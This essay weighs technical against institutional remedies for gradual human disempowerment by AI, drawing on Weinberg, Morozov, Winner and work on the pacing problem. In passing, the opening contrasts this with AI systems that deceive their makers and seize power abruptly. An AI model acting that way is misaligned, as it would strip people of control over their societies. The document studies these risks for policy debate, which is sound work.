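# Technical fixes or institutional change as remedies for AI disempowerment

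## A slow loss of human influence and two kinds of remedy

Gradual disempowerment, or structural disempowerment, is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation on which all three depend, without any AI seizing power. The idea took its present form in January 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this process could end in a permanent loss of human control. Earlier work on severe AI risk had mostly dealt with people who misuse AI, for instance to make a biological weapon, and with AI systems that deceive their makers and then take power abruptly. The paper sets both aside and describes how people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves step by step.

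Much of AI researchers' safety work goes into alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. But Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is "not sufficient". Many engineers have responded with designs for AI that would keep people capable and in charge, while many social scientists and legal scholars have looked to law, ownership and organised labour for remedies.

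### Why societies have served people

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for societies as well as machines. They call an economy or a state aligned when it broadly rewards and produces what people want. They hold that existing societies are fairly well aligned, though not perfectly, and that people have kept them so in two ways. People do this explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it implicitly, because every large organisation depends on human labour and thought. A tax office needs clerks who will carry out its policy, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues say this implicit influence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

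David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author, said in a January 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks that citizens even in Western countries have little direct control over their governments, and that governments have treated them well for two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth.

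Many past regimes seized property, revoked rights and killed their own people. But they still depended on human labour, which left their subjects some influence, and they tended to collapse when they could not meet basic human needs. An automated state would not need its people's labour, so it could neglect their needs without the same risk of collapse.

Competition pushes people out of their roles. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* gives the example of an imaginary hammer maker whose owner likes the staff and has known their families for years. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, customers want the cheapest hammer, and the owner must dismiss the staff or close. The same pressure can reach owners and managers. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a lecture given at Harvard by an OpenAI employee, describes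 a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than any human rival. If human involvement only slows such a company down, its owners have a strong reason to stop steering it.

The least familiar part of the argument concerns culture, where Duvenaud names three changes. Groups with harmful customs used to fail or be absorbed by others, and that pressure has weakened as the world has grown richer and more uniform. Machines are starting to produce culture themselves, and may come to pass ideas to one another with little human involvement. He also expects people to talk to machines so much that a popular chatbot's framing of a controversy may become the default answer to it. An existing problem shows why well-behaved AI might not help. Makers of short videos know that clickbait wastes their viewers' time, and many viewers regret watching it,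 but a maker who switches to something better loses the audience. Giving each maker a perfectly loyal AI assistant would not change that incentive.

### A state that lives on AI profits

The link between need and influence is easiest to see in public finance. In an invented example, a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from taxes on wages and wage earners' purchases and 20 from taxes on company profits. If a general strike halves the wage-based part for a year, the government loses 40 units and has to negotiate. Now suppose AI takes over most paid work, so that the wage-based part falls to 10 units and taxes on AI companies' profits bring in 90. The same strike would cost the government only 5 units, and it could wait the strike out. Workers would have lost influence even though the constitution was unchanged and elections took place as usual.

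The source of a government's revenue also affects its other decisions. A government that depends on taxes from workers eventually loses revenue if it lets schools decay, because less skilled workers earn less and pay less tax. If its revenue no longer depends on workers, neglecting schools saves it money. It would also have less financial reason to fund health care and, if robots can fight and police the streets, less need to keep recruits loyal. Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens because citizens pay taxes and serve in the military, and that states which no longer need them are less likely to be democratic.

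Citizens would live on transfers such as a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. Duvenaud expects many of them to become something like full-time activists, since lobbying for a larger payment would be the only way left to get ahead. Politics would then grow unstable, and governments would be tempted to insulate themselves from it. Governments that kept their citizens meaningfully involved would probably be at a disadvantage against those that did not.

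The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and hardly needs its people's taxes. Kulveit says such states tend to be authoritarian. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It argues that governments should pass a token tax, a tax on the use of AI models measured in the small pieces of text they process, before governments lose their reason to care about their citizens. It also says that most citizens of rentier states live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia, a high-income country, so the comparison works better for political voice than for living standards.

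### How the loss spreads

People who were losing influence over one system might try to use another to regain it. They could vote for laws that protect human jobs, or shame companies that replace their staff. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the pressures on each system "bleed into the others". Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby legislators and shape public opinion. Friendlier laws and attitudes then let them automate further, which gives them more money to spend on influence.

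The cycle can also begin in culture. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), a proposal for governing AI's effects on culture, people get the values they use to govern everything else from culture. Distorted culture leads to distorted politics, then to poor regulation of the economy, then to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. The proposal treats the effects of social media recommendation algorithms on elections and trust in institutions as proof that this has already begun, but it cites only one work for this, from 2014, which is weak support for such a large claim.

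When several systems drift together, each loses its ability to correct the others. Kulveit and colleagues called the resulting loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" in the version of their paper published in July 2025 in the proceedings of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The hypothesis has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, questions scenarios that combine gradual decline with uninterrupted progress in AI.

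### Four families of response

Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but they list approaches in four families: measuring the loss of influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening the influence of people, and aligning whole systems. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a short guide to the problem, describes the proposals in each family and says it is unclear which would work best.

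The list does not separate proposals by who would have to act, which is largely what engineers and social scientists disagree about. A technical remedy is a change that designers make to AI systems themselves. An institutional remedy is a change to law, ownership, bargaining or public bodies. Under these definitions, the proposals divide as follows.

| Family | Proposal | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
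| Measuring the loss | Metrics of human and AI influence in the economy, culture and politics | Mixed |
| Measuring the loss | Plans for spotting warning signs | Institutional |
| Limiting AI influence | Rules that require human oversight | Institutional |
| Limiting AI influence | Progressive taxes on revenue from AI | Institutional |
| Limiting AI influence | Cultural norms that support human agency | Neither |
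| Strengthening human influence | More robust democratic processes | Institutional |
| Strengthening human influence | AI systems that people can understand | Technical |
| Strengthening human influence | AI delegates that represent people's interests and stay competitive | Technical |
| Aligning whole systems | Research on "ecosystem alignment" | Mixed |
| Aligning whole systems | Frameworks for relations between people and AI across a civilisation | Mixed |

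Some of these placings are debatable. Metrics count as mixed because the data are often in the software, while the power to act on them lies elsewhere. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, suggested several metrics in a July 2026 interview, Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. He considers the subtlest way to lose agency to be "agenda control", where people still make the final choice but an AI has already picked the options, so nobody would notice the missing ones.

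An AI delegate negotiates or acts for a person and keeps pace with the systems on the other side. Delegates mainly require engineering, but governments must also let people have them. Ecosystem alignment means preserving human values across the whole web of people, companies and AI systems, whereas alignment usually deals with one system at a time. Laboratory work alone could not achieve this.

Much of the engineers' effort goes into agency-preserving AI, which is designed so that its users keep their skills, judgement and decisions. Part of this is what Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, calls strategic friction, meaning steps where work stops until a person has looked at it. Mitchell, who is not one of the paper's authors, told CBS News that AI developers can build in such steps and that organisations deploying AI can insist on them. Building them in is a technical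 remedy, while insisting on them becomes an institutional one when a law or union contract requires it.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI influence will mostly be stopgaps, which follows from their own account of competition. A limit that keeps people in jobs or involved in decisions reduces the speed or profit that AI would bring, and the larger the reduction, the more a company or country gains by evading the limit.

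### Two rival arguments

Critics of technical remedies argue that if people lose influence because of who owns AI, who profits from it and who must compete with whom, a better-designed assistant will not remove the cause. An employer who can buy a cheap replacement for a worker has little reason to buy a tool that keeps the worker skilled, and a government that fears protest may ban AI that would help its citizens organise one. Critics have two established terms for this perceived mistake. "Technological fix" is the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for solving a social problem by technology with little or no change in social behaviour. Weinberg saw merit in the method, but critics now use the term as a reproach. "Solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term, is the habit of recasting complex social matters as problems with neat technical solutions. These critics think the remedy has to be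 political, and that engineers who offer a product instead may draw effort away from the organising, legal reform and new forms of ownership that could change the incentives.

According to the institutional-slowness argument, laws and public bodies cannot adapt in time to control AI. Legislatures take years to pass a statute and courts take further years to settle its meaning, while companies release new AI models every few months. Legal scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem. Gradual disempowerment makes it worse, because the state is itself one of the systems over which people may lose influence. By the time a parliament agrees on a tax or an oversight rule, it may depend on the companies that the rule would bind. Designers can change an AI system in its next version and reach every user at once, without waiting for a majority. People who make this argument may still think politics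 is important, but they expect it to act too late.

### What the evidence can test

Theory can test whether each argument follows from its premises, and in particular whether a technical remedy could survive the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it cannot establish how strong that competition is. Studies of the professions can show whether engineers and social scientists favour different remedies because of their training, their employers or the tools available to them, though a view held for professional reasons may still be right.

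Historical cases show how past remedies turned out. Road safety allows a comparison between driver education, traffic law and passive protection, meaning safeguards such as airbags that work without any action by the person they protect. Encryption and peer-to-peer networks were attempts to spread power by design, and their later history shows who ended up holding it. The record of legislation can be used to measure the pacing problem, the lag of law behind technology. It also includes crisis bursts, short periods when an emergency lets institutions change much faster than usual. Earlier waves of machinery show what workers kept through law, ownership and organising. In all these cases, however, employers and governments still needed people, so none shows what happens when they no longer do, which is the condition Kulveit and colleagues fear most.

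Experiments can establish whether a particular design leaves its users more skilled or more willing to overrule the machine, usually for small groups and over hours or weeks. Deployed systems give better evidence of whether buyers would choose that design over a cheaper one, because they have budgets, rivals and users who can leave. Some of these systems are used inside government, where their results bear on the argument that institutions are slow. If AI lets a public body do in weeks what used to take it a year, its slowness was partly due to its tools.

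## The argument against technical fixes for political problems

The case against technical fixes is easiest to follow from the case for them, which Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist and the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made at the Harvard Club of New York in April 1966. After years of building bombs and rockets, the United States government was turning to poverty, race relations and decaying cities. In *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked how many of these problems engineers could get round by turning them into technical ones.

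### Weinberg's case for the fix

He thought technical problems were easier for two reasons. First, only a few people have to agree to solve them. President Kennedy decided almost alone to send a man to the moon, and each scientist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to decide only once whether to join. Second, it is easy to check whether a technical solution works. A hydrogen bomb, for example, either goes off or does not. Even the nuclear-powered aircraft project had a clear result, though the government spent about a billion dollars to learn that the aircraft was too difficult to be worth pursuing.

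A social problem has neither advantage. In Weinberg's account, it exists because many people behave in ways that harm society, so a reformer has to persuade many of them to give up something now for a distant common benefit. Nobody can say exactly when a city has had enough renewal or when its air is clean enough. The usual method, which he called "social engineering", uses laws, education and moral appeals to change people's motives. A technological fix leaves people's motives as they are, including greed and laziness, and changes the circumstances in which they act.

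*The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces the idea of the technological fix, which is older than the term, to Howard Scott, who led a movement between the world wars that wanted engineers to replace politicians. Scott liked to tell how passengers kept falling from the running boards of crowded streetcars, despite laws, policing and public education, until engineers built cars without platforms.

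Weinberg's boldest example was the hydrogen bomb. Religious leaders had urged people for centuries to love their neighbours, but wars had continued. The bomb made a large war dangerous even for the leader who ordered it, and Weinberg guessed that such a leader had perhaps an even chance of being killed. He admitted that the resulting peace was fragile and called it "metastable", a physics term for a state that lasts only until a large enough disturbance ends it.

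Of the fixes then emerging, Weinberg thought the most important was probably the intrauterine device (IUD). A woman has to decide to take the contraceptive pill every day, but she accepts an IUD only once. The Indian government was supplying five million IUDs a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. Weinberg claimed only that the device reduced the need for persuasion, not that it removed it. He also passed on economists' suggestion that governments could pay women a flat fee to accept an IUD, which would again rely on a social device. He did not ask whether the women saw the same problem as the officials did.

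Weinberg's most detailed example was water. The United States had a run-off of about 1,100 billion gallons a day and consumed only about 100 billion, yet the East had just been through a shortage. Social engineers proposed using less water, while Weinberg proposed making more by distilling sea water with energy from very large reactors. Removing the salt from a thousand gallons takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours of energy. He hoped that a kilowatt-hour would eventually cost 0.15 cents, which would make the minimum energy cost about half a cent per thousand gallons. Cities such as Los Angeles already paid 20 to 25 cents for that amount of water, which left about 19 cents for the stills, the pipes and the energy that a real plant wastes.

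Weinberg had "little doubt" that huge nuclear plants making both electricity and fresh water would stand on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. He thought the first would probably supply Los Angeles with 150 million gallons a day at about 22 cents per thousand, and that others might follow in Israel and near Lower California. Nobody built the Los Angeles plant, and by 1986 the world had almost no nuclear desalination. Desalination itself did spread, especially around the Persian Gulf, but oil and gas powered most of it.

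The failed forecast counts against Weinberg's claim that technical success is easy to judge. Engineers can see at once whether a still produces fresh water. But whether a reactor and its pipework will deliver that water at 22 cents, to a city willing to sign a contract for it, depends on builders, lenders, regulators and voters, whom his calculation left out.

### What Weinberg conceded

Weinberg answered his own title with a no. Technology would never replace social engineering, he said, because fixes are temporary and create new problems as they solve old ones. What technology could do was "buy time" in which a society might change without violence. (He was more hopeful in front of engineering graduates than when he wrote for social scientists, according to Johnston.)

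Weinberg conceded more in a talk of February 1977, published the next year. *Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978) described a society that applies fixes over fixes until it becomes a patchwork of sticking plasters. He held interstate highways, one of America's most far-reaching fixes, largely responsible for the decay of its major cities. But he insisted that social fixes have side effects too. His examples were Marxism and, on a smaller scale, the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which Congress introduced to save oil. The limit had probably also saved 10,000 lives a year, but it took time from every driver, and a more efficient car would have saved the oil without slowing anyone down.

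Weinberg gave an example from his own field, nuclear power. A study had put the chance of a meltdown at 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that means one meltdown in about 200 years, which Weinberg thought acceptable. With 10,000 reactors, a number he considered possible, it means one every two years. A fix that is safe enough on a small scale can therefore become unsafe as it spreads, unless engineers improve it just as fast.

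Alvin Weinberg, who coined the phrase "technological fix", thought better engineering would not be enough for nuclear power because reactors cannot simply be abandoned. They would need institutions as durable as those of the Dutch, whose dike-keepers have maintained their sea defences for about a thousand years. He wanted to confine American reactors to about a hundred large, permanent sites. Most of the country's 300 or so generating utilities were too small to run such sites, so he proposed a major institutional reform that would change the utilities to suit the technology and put large consortia in charge.

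Agency-preserving AI has similar needs on a smaller scale, and design alone cannot meet them. Somebody would have to check after every update that an assistant still leaves its users able to work without it, and keep checking even if its makers lost interest.

Weinberg's critics could agree with all this and still object. They often conflate five claims under the name of solutionism: a technological fix rests on a wrong description of the problem, it takes a decision out of politics, it leaves incentives in place, its owner controls it, and the promise of it delays reform. Each can be true without the rest, and some are much stronger objections to agency-preserving AI than others.

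### Misdescribing the problem

In an excerpt from *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) published in the magazine Policy Options, Evgeny Morozov argues that solutionists look for an answer before they have examined the question. He adds that some of the things they want to cure, such as inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity, are not faults and are often useful in politics and everyday life. He gives the example of online courses in which students grade one another's work. These courses may teach facts well, but if education means learning to think critically, their designers have solved a different problem.

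People with kinder intentions can make the same mistake. *Technological Fixes*, the Wilson Quarterly's review of the book, recounts Morozov's criticism of a proposal that Facebook recommend friendly strangers in distant countries to its users. The proposal treats people's lack of interest in foreigners as a communication problem, when the reasons may be social, political or psychological. The reviewer admires the book but finds Morozov very selective in his material, so his cases show that the mistake happens, but not how common it is.

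A more exact version comes from computer science. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, criticise attempts to make machine-learning systems fair by adding a mathematical definition of fairness to the software. They name five "traps" for designers:

- The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that has to be fair, such as the people who act on the software's output.
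- The portability trap is to move a design from one social setting to another where its assumptions fail.
- The formalism trap is to treat a contested idea as though a formula could capture it.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- The solutionism trap is to overlook the possibility that the best answer involves no technology.

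"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" illustrates the framing trap with software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The software's makers may guarantee that its scores keep racial disparity in treatment below a certain level, but the judge can overrule its recommendations. Suppose the software recommends detaining 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups. If a judge follows every recommendation for one group and overrules half of them for the other, 20 of every 100 defendants in the first group go to jail and 10 of every 100 in the second, even though the scores meet the guarantee.

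Agency-preserving AI can fail in the same way. A clinic might buy an AI assistant that asks doctors for their own diagnosis before showing its suggestion. If managers then double the number of patients per hour, the doctors will type whatever gets them to the next screen. They will have stopped judging for themselves, even though the software works as designed.

The formalism trap is just as much of a risk. Designers can measure how often users overrule a system or how well users work without it. These measures are reasonable for one person's skill, but they capture little of the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which other people no longer need that person. A translator may keep all her skills and still have no clients. Weinberg mentioned a limiting case that he called fanciful, the soma pills in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which make people happy without improving relations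 between them. An assistant that left its users feeling in charge while their bargaining power disappeared would have a similar but milder effect.

Technologists can reply that part of the problem does lie in the design. If people lose skills because of the way they use a tool, changing the tool is a sensible response. Selbst and colleagues do not reject technical work. Several of them are computer scientists, they call most of the research on fair machine learning excellent on its own terms, and they want designers to treat people and institutions as part of the system. Morozov's defence of inefficiency also supports strategic friction, a kind of agency-preserving AI in which designers add inefficiency on purpose. The charge of misdescription therefore applies fully to anyone who offers agency-preserving AI as the answer to gradual disempowerment, but hardly at all to someone who offers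 it as a way to keep doctors good at diagnosis.

In *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* (2025), Yulu Pi, a researcher at the University of Warwick, makes the charge against AI safety as a whole. She objects that the field assumes artificial general intelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, will arrive, and so studies how to manage it without asking whether anybody should build it. She points out that societies have limited research into nuclear weapons and human embryos. Her warning that a belief in inevitability can fulfil itself is plausible. But her evidence that the outcome is open is experts' disagreement about when or whether such AI will come, which is equally a reason to prepare for it, and a designer can prepare for it while also voting for a ban.

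### Settling political questions by design

The best-known argument that designers make political decisions is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), an essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people. His most famous example is the roughly two hundred low bridges over Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner says that Robert Moses, who planned much of New York's road system, had them built low to keep out the twelve-foot buses that poor and black people relied on, which limited their access to the public park at Jones Beach. Winner takes the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and later scholars have disputed it.

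The argument does not depend on Moses's motives. Winner notes that buses, buildings and pavements kept many disabled people out of public life through neglect rather than intent. He compares technical decisions to acts of legislation because both set the terms on which people live together for a long time. Designers have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, he argues, and afterwards money, equipment and habit make the early choices hard to change.

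Designing an AI assistant involves many such choices. Its designers decide which options a user sees first, when the system interrupts, and whose side it takes when an employer and an employee disagree. Hundreds of millions of people may live with a default that a small team chose. An article in The Conversation, published in 2023 before Britain's AI safety summit, made this objection to the whole project of alignment. It argued that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", because technologists then decide which risks and values count, when that should be decided through public debate and democratic institutions. The article grants that alignment research may still be useful.

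Selbst and colleagues argue that the meaning of fairness changes as courts, legislatures and social movements contest it, so fixing one meaning in code picks a side without a transparent process. The meaning of agency can be disputed in the same way. A trade union might say that workers have agency when they can refuse a system together, while a software company might measure it by how often an individual worker clicks "reject".

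Weinberg answered critics who claimed to speak for the public by pointing out that Americans in 1966 liked green lawns and swimming pools. He asked what right a water expert had to make them use less if engineers could supply more. A planner who rations water also decides for other people, and a technical fix that gives them more choice may leave them freer than a rule does. Technologists can add that every AI assistant must have some default behavior, so designers who don't think about users' agency still end up with a default, and probably a worse one.

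This reply works for technologies that Winner considers flexible, whose political effects depend on the arrangement somebody chooses, but not for those he calls inherently political. The atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command in any country that has one, and he thought nuclear power would push societies the same way, since the danger of stolen plutonium would justify surveillance and searches. Weinberg came close to agreeing in a later remark, quoted by Johnston, that nuclear energy does best where the political structure is "elitist". AI assistants seem to be flexible, because a company can change who sets the defaults without rebuilding the system. The objection is strong where a supplier alone sets the defaults, but weak where users, a works council or an elected body can change them.

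Opening up such decisions is harder than critics sometimes suggest. Pi criticises the British summit for closed discussions among selected experts and prefers the French AI summit, which gathered more than 10,000 contributions from citizens and 200 from experts. She admits that the French consultation mainly reflected European and American views. It also shows only that many people will contribute when asked, not that they had any say in the result.

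### Leaving incentives in place

Weinberg thought it a strength that a technological fix does not require people to become better, but others saw this as a weakness. According to Johnston, the philosopher Arne Naess argued in the 1970s that enthusiasm for such fixes favours current ways of life and the economic interests behind them. The philosopher Alan Drengson added that an incomplete fix can hide the source of a larger problem.

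Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester describes how old incentives can shape the effects of a new machine even when nobody means harm. Researchers at the University of California developed the harvester from the late 1940s, and it cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton. But each machine cost more than 50,000 dollars, so only large growers could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who studied the case concluded that the developers had no wish to concentrate the industry, but the university's long habit of research that suited big farms was enough to produce that result.

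By Weinberg's standard, agency-preserving AI for the workplace is a poor technological fix. He admired fixes that spread because people want them for selfish reasons. Drivers would buy his imagined electric car because it was cheaper to run, and cleaner air would follow. An assistant that makes employees think for themselves usually costs the buyer something. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company settles 100 claims a day with an ordinary assistant and 80 with one that first asks for the clerk's own view. A company that chooses the second assistant needs a quarter more clerks for the same work. The benefit, a workforce that can still judge a claim, comes later and goes partly to the clerks and to society. Weinberg gave a nearly identical case as an example of a hard social problem, in which a landlord has to repair a tenement at his own expense for the good of the neighbourhood.

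A technologist could answer that incentives vary. Where mistakes are expensive, as in aviation or surgery, a company may profit from staff who notice when a machine is wrong, and engineers can make checking its work quicker and cheaper. Technology can also change incentives, as Weinberg thought the hydrogen bomb had done. An AI delegate that bargains for a tenant gives the landlord a new reason to offer fair terms, and the tenant doesn't need to be persuaded to want one. The objection applies fully to tools that an employer buys but that mainly benefit others. It is much weaker for tools that people buy for themselves, at least until the other side buys a more capable one.

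### The owner's control

The owner of a technical fix may also have different purposes from the people it is meant to help. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about 500,000 dollars on pneumatic moulding machines for the foundry of his Chicago reaper factory. According to the historian Robert Ozanne, whose research Winner relies on, the machines produced worse castings at a higher cost. They also let McCormick use unskilled workers to replace the skilled men who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

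Winner also mentions the historian David Noble's comparison of two systems for automating machine tools. The two systems had similar electronic and mechanical parts but very different consequences for the power of managers and workers on the shop floor. This is encouraging for designers because it means that design details matter, but factory owners bought the machine tools and so chose between the systems.

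Most people use AI that runs on a company's computers, and the company can change it at any time. In the institutional-slowness argument, this is an advantage because an improvement can reach every user at once, but a change for the worse can too. A company under pressure from investors could shorten the pause in which users form their own opinion, or make its assistant recommend the company's own services more often, and few users would notice. Users whose skills depend on the company's goodwill therefore have agency that the company can take away.

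Pi extends the argument from products to research. Companies that build advanced AI pay for much of the work on its safety and hire independent researchers. She thinks this influences which questions people consider legitimate, so that they ask how to deploy AI safely and stop asking whether to develop it. She describes evaluation organisations that share funders with the policy institutes that recommend evaluation. These conflicts of interest are real, but her short commentary gives no case in which a funder changed a finding. Researchers may also choose narrow questions because they can answer them.

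Technologists have two replies. The first is that institutions also have controllers, and a company that can influence its own engineers can also lobby a regulator. The second is that designers can give users control. If a person runs a model on her own machine, its maker cannot suddenly change it. Winner allowed that solar power, which households can own, may suit democracy better than large power stations do, but he added that its social effects would depend on the particular hardware and the institutions that supply it. The argument against technical fixes therefore applies fully to an assistant that only its supplier can change, but only partly to one that users run themselves, since they will still rely on someone to train the next version.

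### Delaying reform

Finally, Morozov argues that even a fix that works may do harm by making a better reform harder to win. The prospect of cheap and almost immediate results undermines support for more demanding projects. In his example, a university could pay for both online courses and close contact with professors, but cost-conscious administrators will prefer whatever produces the most graduates per dollar.

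The mechanism works only if the same people are choosing between the fix and the reform and believe the fix makes the reform unnecessary. A parliament considering a law on human oversight of AI might be in that position if suppliers could point to an oversight feature they had already built. The article in The Conversation described something similar in OpenAI's 2023 plan for "superalignment", which was to build an AI of roughly human ability to help align more powerful ones. It argued that the plan postponed the question of whose values the systems should follow.

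A more recent version of the charge is that promises about AI in general delay regulation. According to an October 2026 opinion piece in Truthout, 74% of Americans favour stricter regulation of AI, but Congress largely opposes it because lawmakers believe that technological progress benefits society by itself and fear losing a race with China. The piece gives evidence of delay, but little evidence that a technical remedy caused it. The lawmakers it quotes talk about innovation, free markets and China, and none says that better design has made a law unnecessary. The piece is also unreliable about the technology, since it describes current AI as mindless text prediction a few paragraphs after reporting that a security company had used AI tools to find critical flaws in software behind about 70% of the web.

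Weinberg replied that a fix gives people time, and whether that is good depends on how they use it. In his example, the hydrogen bomb was supposed to hold off war until rich and poor countries had settled their differences, and he could not promise that they would. A fix can also prepare the way for a rule, since legislators find it easier to require something that already exists. This claim could be checked against the history of seat belts and airbags. Morozov's objection applies to agency-preserving AI when a company offers it to avoid a law, but it has little force against engineers who build a pause into a system and then ask a legislature to make the pause compulsory.

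## The argument that institutions are too slow

Weinberg's claim that a technological fix buys time assumes that engineers can act sooner than governments. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn gave an early explanation of why they might. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from the laws, customs and beliefs people use to live with it. He argued that material culture accumulates quickly because inventors build on earlier inventions, while people revise their rules only after machines have changed their lives. He called this delay "cultural lag".

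His main example was industrial accidents. From about 1870, American factories injured growing numbers of workers, but judges kept applying rules from the age of small workshops that rarely let injured workers win damages. Most states passed workers' compensation laws only after 1910. Employers saved money while the old rules lasted, so they had a reason to prolong the delay.

The mathematician John von Neumann, in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), attributed the mismatch to geography. Faster machines had not shortened most activities, he argued, because human reactions and habits set their pace. People had instead used the speed to do things on a larger scale, and companies, markets and states had grown to match. This growth absorbed the tensions caused by new technology until the world began to run out of room. Nuclear weapons could now affect the whole planet, while each government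 still controlled only its own territory.

Von Neumann rejected bans on technology. Useful and dangerous techniques lie so close together that even military secrecy separated them for only about five years. A ban would also need a worldwide enforcer, and if the world could agree on one, it would already have solved its political problems. He expected people to get by through "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and to develop new political procedures. Some of his forecasts failed, such as his suggestion that energy might be free within a few decades, but he had warned that most first guesses about the social effects of technology are wrong.

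That uncertainty is half of the dilemma that David Collingridge of Aston University described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot yet see what harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, jobs, factories and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A government may therefore act before it understands the harm, or wait for evidence until it has lost control. Collingridge's advice, much of it for engineers, was to introduce technologies gradually and keep them easy to alter, so that people could learn from mistakes without heavy losses.

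Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the pacing problem in 2011. He argued that technologies such as computer chips improve exponentially, while legislatures are often deadlocked, regulators struggle to revise their own rules and courts take years. For example, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, feared it would destroy the Earth and asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it. A court spokesperson said a ruling could take several years. As a result of such delays, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others under none. Marchant thought societies could slow science down or make law more adaptable, and he considered the first very unlikely for anything with economic or military value. He therefore looked for ways to help law adapt faster, such as statutes that expire unless legislators renew them. None of these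 four writers concluded that engineers should take over from institutions.

### The argument applied to AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how the pacing problem applies to AI. AI can change so much while legislators negotiate a law that the law is outdated before it takes effect. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which such a threshold does not count.

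Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", which is close to Collingridge's. Early action may entrench useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. They add that a government may lack evidence that already exists, a problem that has little to do with time. Developers know what went wrong in training and how a model performed in internal tests, and they often have more capable systems than the public does.

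Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, applies the idea to robots that run on general AI models and divides the delay into three parts. Observational lag is the time before officials can see what is happening, institutional lag is the time they then take to act, and distributive lag is the time before help reaches the people affected. For example, if warehouse robots take over the carrying while workers go on picking and packing, the work and its pace change but employment statistics do not, because nobody loses a job. Liu says the lag ends only when officials change a binding rule, open a formal regulatory or competition review, or provide money or other support. A public statement or preliminary consultation is not enough. He concedes that such robots are still mostly in research, pilots or early commercial use, so his case is largely a forecast.

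For gradual disempowerment, the argument has four premises:

1. AI changes society faster than institutions respond.
2. People lose influence during the delay.
3. They cannot easily regain it afterwards.
4. The designers of AI can protect people's influence sooner than institutions can.

The conclusion that technical remedies should take the lead depends on all four premises. If institutions respond in time, they can remedy the problem themselves. If people lose nothing during the delay, a late law is good enough. If people can regain what they lost, a late law can repair the damage, as workers' compensation did for later generations of workers, though not for those already hurt. And if designers are no quicker than parliaments, institutional delay is no reason to rely on designers instead.

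Even if all four premises are true, slowing AI down remains an option. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, thousands of researchers and technology leaders called for a public pause in March 2023. The pause never happened, and companies kept building more capable systems. People who favour technical remedies because institutions are slow usually also assume that nobody can slow AI enough.

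### Whether law always lags

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the image of a race. It treats law and technology as two runners whose positions somebody could measure. She asks instead what legal problem a particular technology causes, and finds four kinds:

- People may need a new rule, for instance to ban or encourage the technology.
- Nobody may know how an existing rule applies.
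- An existing rule may cover too much or too little.
- The reason for an existing rule may have disappeared.

Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, cause none of these problems and need no change in the law. When problems do arise, courts, agencies and law reform bodies can deal with many of them without a new statute. By this account, institutions may cope well with AI in one field and badly in another, so an average speed for "the law" is a poor guide to either field.

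Her account is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because she deliberately leaves out the combined effect of many small changes, which matters most here. She notes that small gains in speed or cost rarely need a legal response individually, though together they may change the economy enough to require reform. Replacing one clerk with software breaks no law and raises no new legal question, so even if millions of employers do it, courts may never hear a case that addresses the total effect.

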